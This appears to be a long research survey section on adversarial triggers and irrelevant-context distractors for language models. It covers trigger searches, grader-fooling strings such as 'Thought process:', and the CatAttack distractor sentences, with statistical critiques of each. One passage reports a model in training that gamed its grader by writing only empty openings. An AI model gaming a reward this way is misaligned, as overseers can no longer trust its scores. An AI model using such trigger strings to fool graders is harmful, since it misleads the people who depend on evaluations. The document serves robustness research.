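In this attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, unlike in the one that pastes a traffic light onto a bee. It also doesn't explain why the table model came to rely on "not". Another of the model's habits is easier to trace to the data. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the model picked the first row, which is correct only if the table lists the countries in order of rank. Its accuracy was 23% on a version of the test with tables altered to expose such habits. Someone who looked through the tables could well have predicted this shortcut.

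Attribution also helps explain why some of Jia and Liang's sentences fail. Mudrakarta and colleagues studied 1,000 of them on a newer reading model. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on, it fooled the model 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. For the question of who was Count of Melfi, "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the model, but the same sentence with "Melfi" in place of "Bracco" did.

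### Universal triggers

Mudrakarta and colleagues still had to write their phrases by hand. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, automated the search for short strings of words that cause a chosen mistake on any input. They used the gradient only to rank possible replacements for each word. If $e$ is the embedding of the current word and $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over many inputs, the search looks for the word whose embedding $e'$ gives the lowest value of

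$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_e L$$

For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word is at (1, 1) and the gradient is (2, −1). A word at (0, 1) should change the loss by −2, and a word at (1, 4) by −3, so the second looks better. But the formula is a linear approximation, which becomes less reliable the further the new word is from the current one. The program therefore tries the best-ranked words on real inputs and keeps those that lower the loss.

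The search found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews made a model label many of them negative, lowering its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded obvious sentiment words such as "amazing", which would have been trivial results. Fiennes is an actor's surname and Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*, so the model may have picked up these associations from a handful of reviews. A person could hardly have guessed these associations, and the phrases are no easier to interpret than a noisy patch.

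Other triggers were easier to trace. One was "nobody", the word that Mu and Andreas later found by examining a neuron in a model that compares two sentences. At the start of the second sentence, it turned 99.43% of "follows" answers into "contradicts" in one model. Wallace and colleagues compared their triggers with a simple count, the pointwise mutual information between a word $w$ and a class $c$:

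$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

If a word appears in 1% of sentences and a third of all sentences are contradictions, we would expect by chance that 0.33% of sentences are contradictions containing the word. If the actual share is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI, its natural log, is 1. "Nobody" had the highest PMI for contradictions. Three other words with a high PMI ("no", "tv" and "naked") each brought a model's accuracy on "follows" pairs below 4%, so for this dataset, counting words is enough to find an attack without any search.

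For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues fixed a false answer, such as "new york" for all "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it. One resulting trigger, "; : ' where new york may area where they", made the model answer "new york" 46.7% of the time. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" raised this to 49.2%, so the surrounding words mattered more than the answer. But strings built from high-PMI words did little better than the false answer alone. The triggers work partly because of how the models use the question. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" worked every time.

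### When the added words change the right answer

A trigger does not mislead a model if it makes the target answer correct. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in fact-checking programs. The strongest triggers were often words such as "not" and "neither", which reverse a claim and so make the new verdict correct. To avoid this, the paper adds a term to the search that favours words with little effect on the claim's meaning.

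The same objection applies to "nobody". When the second sentence follows from the first, adding almost any statement to it can change that, so near-zero accuracy on these pairs exaggerates the fault. Contradictions are a fairer test because a sentence that contradicts another usually still does after an irrelevant phrase is added. On contradictory pairs, Wallace and colleagues' single words lowered the accuracy of three models by an average of only 8 to 19 points.

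*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added two filters to the word search to make the triggers more natural. One allowed only common sequences of word types, such as adverb-adjective-noun. The other penalised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The search still allowed sentiment words, and one of the triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The best triggers cut a model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 4%, but a review that starts with a phrase like that is no longer clearly positive, so the model's changed answer may not be a mistake.

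### Searching the latent space of a text generator

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used a generative prior for text. Their generator turns a list of random numbers $n$ into a phrase. As with BigGAN, they kept the generator and the classifier fixed and changed only the input numbers, following the gradient of the classifier's loss:

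$$n_{t+1}=\Pi\big[\,n_t+\eta\,\nabla_{n}L\,\big]$$

$\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the numbers back when they move too far from the starting point, a limit like the one Hu and colleagues put on BigGAN's inputs. The generator's choice of whole words would block the gradient, so Song and colleagues used a smooth approximation of that choice. They ran the search from 256 random starting points and picked the final trigger by its effect on the classifier and its naturalness, measured with the language model GPT-2.

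The eight-word trigger "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%, and another, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", reduced it on negative reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%. Wallace and colleagues' method, with the same trigger length and vocabulary, reduced accuracy further, to 15.5% and 2.9%. As with image patches, the prior weakened the attack somewhat. When raters compared a trigger from each method, 78% found Song and colleagues' more natural. When they judged texts one at a time, they called only 44% of the texts with these triggers natural, compared with 83% of unaltered texts.

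These triggers are readable, but some of them hint at the target. Mentions of an accident and empty windows are gloomy, and "deeply affected" is close to what a reviewer might write in praise. The phrase "combined energy efficiency" is better evidence of a shortcut, because it expresses no opinion of a film yet lowered the accuracy on negative reviews to 20.0%. On pairs of contradictory sentences, an eight-word trigger about people helping with training cut the accuracy from 79.8% to 26.8%, although adding it should not normally change the right answer.

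Different models share some of the weaknesses that the triggers exploit. Triggers made for one type of network lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on BERT, a larger and more modern model, by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones.

### Buttons and menus from web pages

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, looked for triggers that a model acquires before anyone trains it for a task. The language model RoBERTa learned from a large collection of text by filling in missing words. Developers can turn such a model into a classifier by having it fill in a blank. To classify a film review, they add "It was a ___ movie" and train the model to choose between words such as "good" and "bad".

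Xu and colleagues searched for strings that made RoBERTa worse at filling in blanks in Wikipedia text, then tried the strings on classifiers built from it. The search never used the classifiers. The strings included "Email Cancel Send", "Videos Loading Replay" and "Copy Transcript Share". Putting "Videos Loading Replay" in front of a false report that Barack Obama had resigned changed a classifier's label from "fake" to "real".

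The researchers tested six tasks and counted an attack as successful if any of three strings changed a correct answer. Their best five-word strings succeeded 49.9% of the time on average, compared with about 18% for random words. The same strings succeeded about 41% of the time against classifiers built from BERT.

The researchers attributed the triggers to unclean training data, because text collected from the web often includes the labels of buttons and menus. The strings do resemble such labels, and two of them ("edit ] As" and "disorder.[ edit") look like the editing links on Wikipedia pages. But the researchers inferred the cause from how the strings look, and others, such as "organisers Crimes Against", fit it less well. The triggers also worked against BERT, which is a problem for this explanation because BERT was trained on books and the text of Wikipedia articles, which contain few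 such labels. Researchers could test the explanation by training one model on the original text and another on a cleaned version, then running the search on both.

The weakness also depends on how much the classifier is trained afterward. These classifiers were trained on only 16 examples per class, or 64 for two harder tasks, and more examples made the attack weaker. On conventional classifiers, which add a new output layer, triggers found by a similar search barely beat random words (about 9% against 7%).

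### Phrases that earn a passing grade

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, often as part of training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally found a weakness in such graders. A model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the grader, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them as correct.

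The researchers then gave ten such empty answers to a range of graders, along with the question and the correct reference answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 90.8% of the time, GPT-4o 53.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 6.4%. On harder problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it 44.5% of the time. All three graders are now old. When the researchers left the question out of the grading instructions, Qwen2.5-72B's average error on GSM8K for the ten answers fell from 87.6% to zero. The grader may have been checking whether the reference answer solved the problem instead of comparing it with the submitted answer.

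Zhao and colleagues also searched for new triggers in text with embeddings similar to those of known ones. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the search covered 1.5 million sentences. It found "mental process", which is close to "Thought process:". GPT-4o accepted "mental process" 16.1% of the time on GSM8K, but it accepted a single blank space 35.9% of the time, so the similarity may explain little of the effect.

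*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) replaced the known phrases with a search through text to which the grader itself assigns high probability. Starting from the question and a cue for a solution, the program repeatedly extends the most probable continuations, up to seven tokens, and tests each as an answer. The grader serves as the generative prior, and the search needs no gradient. The single word "Okay," made Qwen3-30B accept 50% to 87% of the answers it had correctly rejected, depending on the problem set.

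In 22 of 24 combinations of grader and problem set, at least one of the strings found fooled the grader on more than 90% of the problems. That figure makes the attack look stronger, because in one case there were 936 strings to choose from. The median string alone worked on 30.3% of problems. These rates are for strings that replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead added strings to the end of a wrong solution, the success rate was 58.1% for the grader Omni-Judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models.

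Li and colleagues helped separate artefacts from a weakness to ordinary language by removing every string that contained special symbols, markers of who is speaking, or words that announce an answer or verdict. The success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% on Qwen3-30B. They also ran the search directly on Omni-Judge and found 526 strings that it accepted, but 491 of these were correctly accepted because they contained the right answer.

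### A text version of SNAFUE

Casper and colleagues proposed an embedding search for language models in their 2022 paper on SNAFUE, the automated search for natural image patches. Because gradient methods struggle with discrete words, they suggested changing the model's internal activations, where small steps are possible, and then looking for natural phrases with a similar effect. For a classifier of film reviews, it could work like this:

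1. A program searches for a change in the activations of one layer that makes the model label positive reviews negative.
2. It runs a large collection of phrases through the model and records their activations.
3. It inserts the phrases whose activations best match the change into new reviews, and measures how often the label flips.

Casper and colleagues thought this approach might compete with methods that need people to write the phrases, or that train a language generator by trial and error, which can be unstable and take a lot of compute. Nobody appears to have built it. Song and colleagues search a latent space, but it belongs to a separate generator, which writes the phrase. Zhao and colleagues search a large collection of real text, but they start from triggers they already know. They also can't have used GPT-4o's own activations, which are closed to outsiders.

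Every synthetic patch in the image version is a picture that the classifier can process. This advantage would be hard to reproduce with text, because a change made directly to a text model's activations may not match anything a phrase could produce. A phrase's activations also depend on the words around it, so the program would probably have to record each phrase within several reviews.

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features, offer another way to find candidates. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied one to a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active for each token. Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks the features by the mistakes that accompany them. If a feature is active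 in 200 articles, and 30 of those are science articles that the model labels "business", its score for that mistake is 15%. A user can then read the passages that activate the feature most.

The tool does not produce an attack. A feature may accompany a mistake without causing it, and some of the five doctoral students who tried the tool couldn't tell whether the model or the article's label was wrong. The students also found that a passage copied out of an article did not always activate the feature as it had in the original. To test whether a high-scoring feature causes the mistake, someone would have to write a phrase that activates it, add the phrase to science articles that the model classifies correctly, and count how many the model then labels "business". Phrases for features unrelated to the mistake would serve as the control, as with "please answer" and "do you know".

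## Do irrelevant sentences reveal shortcuts in reasoning models?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps give it a chance to identify irrelevant sentences, so it should be harder to mislead than a classifier of film reviews. School math problems are a good way to test this because each has one right answer, and adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change it.

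### Distractors in school problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 GSM8K problems that models of the time could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. For example, a problem that asks how many fairground tickets Jeanne still has to buy might include a sentence about how far her neighbour rides to the bus station every day. They varied whether the sentence fitted the topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to the problem's characters, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem. The resulting benchmark, GSM-IC, has 58,052 examples.

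An OpenAI model from 2022 solved 95% of the unaltered problems when it had a worked example to follow. But whichever prompting method was used, it still solved at most 18% of its originally solved problems under every kind of distractor. This measure is very strict, since a model that failed at random on 2% of the versions would solve all 100 versions of a problem only 13% of the time. The 18% therefore doesn't mean that a typical distractor caused a wrong answer 82% of the time.

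The size of the added number made no notable difference, but overlap in wording with the problem did. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information helped, and so did including irrelevant information in the worked examples. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, so the model could almost always produce the right answer despite the distractor.

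Mirzadeh, Alizadeh-Vahid and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the distractors look more relevant. They named the dataset GSM-NoOp because the added clause requires no operation. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Eight worked examples did not restore accuracy for most models, even when all eight were versions of the same problem.

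Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the training data contained similar problems in which the extra clause did call for a subtraction. They also noticed that models tended to treat the word "discount" as a cue to multiply, whatever the context. They concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason formally.

Part of their evidence for this conclusion has since weakened. They had also found that accuracy dropped when they changed only the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Half of those eight changes were explained by the new problems having larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses.

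### Separating the clause from its length and its numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt it. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each type of problem, and a person picked one that was plausible but irrelevant to the answer. Qu and Gomes also wrote two neutral sentences of the same length, one that repeated the distracting clause's numbers without suggesting a calculation and one that had no digits. A fourth version had an extra clause that required one more step. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each addition when the models worked step by step.

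| Model | Neutral, no digits | Neutral, same numbers | Distracting clause | Clause that needs one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

Added length alone lowered scores by at most one point. An unneeded number lowered them by another 2 to 7 points, and the remaining drop of 12 to 23 points depended on the clause seeming to call for a calculation. The models were much better at taking a necessary extra step than at leaving out an unnecessary one.

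Qu and Gomes then looked for where in Llama the mistake arises. They took problems that the model solved with the neutral sentence but not with the distracting clause, and copied its activations for the problem text from the neutral run into the distracted run. Copying at any layer up to the 22nd of 80 completely restored the right answer's probability. By layer 36, copying had almost no effect. Their other experiments suggest that the model settles between these two layers which operations to perform.

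In those layers they found 134 attention heads (units that move information between words) that read the clause and pushed against the distracted step. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling the output of a similar number of heads elsewhere corrected 19%. Doubling the output of the heads that pushed towards the distracted step also corrected 33%, so the two groups don't simply oppose each other. The experiments are still good evidence that the model makes the mistake when planning the calculation, not when reading the problem or doing the arithmetic.

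### CatAttack

The irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp came from people or templates. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such sentences. Their target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, was too slow and expensive to attack directly, so they used a cheaper model from the same family, DeepSeek V3, as a proxy.

1. An attacker model, GPT-4o, adds a phrase before or after a mathematics problem and checks that the problem itself has not changed.
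2. The proxy model answers the altered problem.
3. A judge model compares the answer with the known solution.
4. If the answer is right, the attacker sees the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.

They started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any attack. For 574 of the remaining 1,618 problems (35%), the search found an altered version that V3 got wrong. They then gave the 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 of them wrong.

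These numbers overstate the effect of the added phrases. When people checked the altered problems that R1 had got wrong, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 of the 114. The 35% also lacks a control. If V3 had a 2% chance of error every time it saw an unaltered problem, 20 attempts would produce at least one error on

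$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%$$

of the problems. Sending each unaltered problem to V3 20 times would have shown how much of the 35% came from the phrases.

From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that do not depend on the problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
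- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The researchers added each of three irrelevant sentences to 225 new problems and ran every version six times. They report that the three sentences together raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. The Decoder described this as a tripling in *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*.

### Three sentences, three chances

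The 4.5% counts a problem as broken if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. The early version of the paper describes the 1.5% as the error rate over ten runs on each unaltered problem, and it gives no figure for three attempts at an unaltered problem. Three independent attempts with a 1.5% chance of error each would produce at least one error in

$$1-(1-0.015)^3\approx 4.4\%$$

of cases. The second model in the test, a smaller one trained on R1's answers, rose from 2.8% to 8.0%. Three independent attempts at 2.8% would give 8.2%. The headline result is therefore about what one would expect if the sentences did nothing.

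The separate results for each sentence are more informative. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the baseline.

| Model | Savings advice | Cats | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller model trained on R1 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The cat sentence, which gave the paper its title, had no effect on R1 and little on the smaller model, although the paper's abstract claims that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The other two sentences may have had a real effect on R1, but 1.5% of 225 problems is about three and 3% is about seven, so a few unusual problems could account for the difference.

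Errors also tend to fall on the same problems. If the three sentences had caused errors independently on R1, their combined error rate would have been about 6.9%, but Rajeev and colleagues measured 4.5%. Errors in repeated attempts at unaltered problems would probably overlap in the same way, so the right baseline for three attempts is somewhat below 4.4%. A fair comparison might therefore still show a real effect. The average error rate over the three sentences, 1.6 times the baseline for R1 and 1.5 times for the smaller model, is a better estimate of its size than a factor of three.

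Rajeev and colleagues found that the sentences also made answers longer. In 28% of cases, R1's answer was more than 1.5 times as long as its answer to the unaltered problem. This result needs the same control, because two answers to an identical problem also differ in length.

### Three explanations of a distractor's effect

A distractor that causes errors may not reveal a shortcut. The three examples that Rajeev and colleagues give from their attack on V3 each fit a different explanation.

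In the first, Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months. Kim's monthly revenue must be $4,000, of which $2,500 is profit. With the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is the revenue if the $2,500 is only 80% of the profit (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625). V3 seems to have used the 20% from the advice, as a model would if it had learned that every number in a problem matters.

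The second problem is to find the probability of at least ten heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. The answer is 7/128, but after the cat sentence V3 gave 7/32, which is four times as large. Dividing one time too many by the 1/4 chance of two heads gives this number. That is an ordinary mistake in a conditional probability problem and has no apparent connection to cats. If the sentence had any effect, it was probably only to make the model less accurate in general.

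The third example illustrates anchoring, where a suggested number pulls an answer towards it. The problem asks for Bob's weight, and the added sentence suggests 175 pounds. The paper reports that V3 answered 171.43 before the hint and 160 after it. But 160 is correct, so either the hint corrected the model or, more likely, the paper swapped the two numbers. R1 shows anchoring more clearly on a geometry problem whose solution is 61. With the hint, R1 ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem suggested a value of about 175, and answered 175.

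Each explanation makes a different prediction, which a control can test.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule that every number matters | Shuffle the sentence's words, or put its number in a sentence that suggests no calculation | Most of the damage disappears |
| Anchoring on a suggested answer | Suggest different numbers for the same problem | The wrong answers follow the suggested number |
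| General loss of accuracy | Add neutral text of the same length | The neutral text does as much damage |

All three comparisons also require sampling the unaltered problem as many times as the altered ones. Mudrakarta and colleagues took a similar precaution by comparing their misleading phrases with harmless ones such as "please answer".

The evidence suggests that a single irrelevant sentence doesn't generally lower accuracy. Neutral text without digits lowered the accuracy of Qu and Gomes's models by at most a point. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that irrelevant or random text lowered the score of the correct next word only slightly in most models. Related text could even help. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia, it became more likely to answer "Spanish".

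The effect of the distracting clauses fits a learned rule much better, but the rule must be more specific than "use every number", because numbers in neutral sentences did much less harm. It may be closer to "turn any clause that sounds like a step into a step". The evidence for anchoring is the weakest because it comes from one hint with one number. The hint is also not irrelevant, because a person who took the question for a teacher's tip might give it some weight too.

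### Do newer models still fail?

No published study seems to have run GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp on the strongest models of late 2026. The three models that Qu and Gomes tested all date from 2024, and tests of newer models use other problems.

The broadest study, Akimitsu's *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passages had a median length of 37 words and looked relevant, but they did not change the correct answers. Each model answered every version five times, so both versions had the same number of attempts. Adding the passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4.

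| Type of model | Number | Accuracy without the passage | With the passage | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the three groups lost similar numbers of points and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But as a share of their right answers, the reasoning models lost about half as much as the models without a reasoning mode. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so it is hard to tell which measure describes the effect better. Reasoning did not remove the problem by either measure, but it made the mistakes less uniform. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while the reasoning models' answers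 varied. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss caused by irrelevant sentences.

The design compares the passage with no passage, so it can't show how much of the loss came from added length. Other results suggest that length matters little for short problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on four-step deductions mixed with irrelevant rules. Most models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and some, including qwen3.5-9b, still made no mistakes with 128. But the reasoning model deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% accuracy with 64, so being a reasoning model did not reliably help here either.

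### Longer distractors, retrieval and pictures

Models that search for documents or use other software often receive pages of irrelevant material. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds three kinds of irrelevant material to 11 existing tests: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

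| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions over several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| MultiHop-RAG (the same kind) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TauBench (customer service for a shop) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

When the model had to find facts in documents, random text did almost no harm and look-alike text did a lot. In mathematics, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of text, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and each is worth more than 3 points. DeepSeek R1 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Look-alike text cut its AIME score from 76.0 to 41.4 but its MuSiQue score only from 80.0 to 67.2. A distractor's effect therefore depends partly on the model.

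Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, which are this large because they use the harmonic mean, and a single score near zero pulls that down sharply. For the model with the 80.6% drop, a small one trained on R1's answers, the ordinary average of the 11 scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean.

They also found that answers with longer reasoning were less accurate when distractors were present. This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning makes distraction worse, because models also write more when a problem is hard for them. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that models with reasoning training mentioned irrelevant objects in pictures more often than their base models did, and that these mentions were concentrated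 in wrong answers. However, a model that is already failing to solve a problem may mention more of what it sees.

Language models that grade answers have accepted empty openings such as "Thought process:" as solutions. This is still the closest evidence for these models, but it does not show whether an irrelevant sentence changes the grade of a real answer, because the openings replaced the whole answer.

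### Training data and people

If models turn irrelevant clauses into calculations because their training problems rarely contained such clauses, training on problems that do contain them should reduce the habit. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial problems in which they controlled which quantities depend on which, then added irrelevant quantities. These led models to choose the wrong steps and make arithmetic mistakes. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, including on problems unlike those in training.

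Lee and colleagues obtained a smaller gain with Qwen3-4B. Rewarding the model for right answers raised its average score on look-alike text from 24.6 to 31.5, and also rewarding it for picking out the useful information raised the score to 33.4. Training it on example solutions instead lowered the score to 16.7.

These experiments show that training can weaken the habit, but they don't show that a lack of distractors in the original data caused it. To test that, someone could count how many problems in a model's training data contain a number the solution never uses. They could then train two copies of a small model, one on the problems as they are and one on a version with unused numbers added to many of them, and compare how often each copy subtracts the small kiwis.

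A comparison with people would also help, since pupils practise on much the same kind of problem. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and adults. Rajeev and colleagues assume that people would ignore their three sentences, but did not test this. Nobody appears to have tested people with both the distracting clauses and the neutral sentences on the same set of problems. If pupils also subtracted the five small kiwis, the mistake would look more like something textbook problems teach than a peculiarity of language models.
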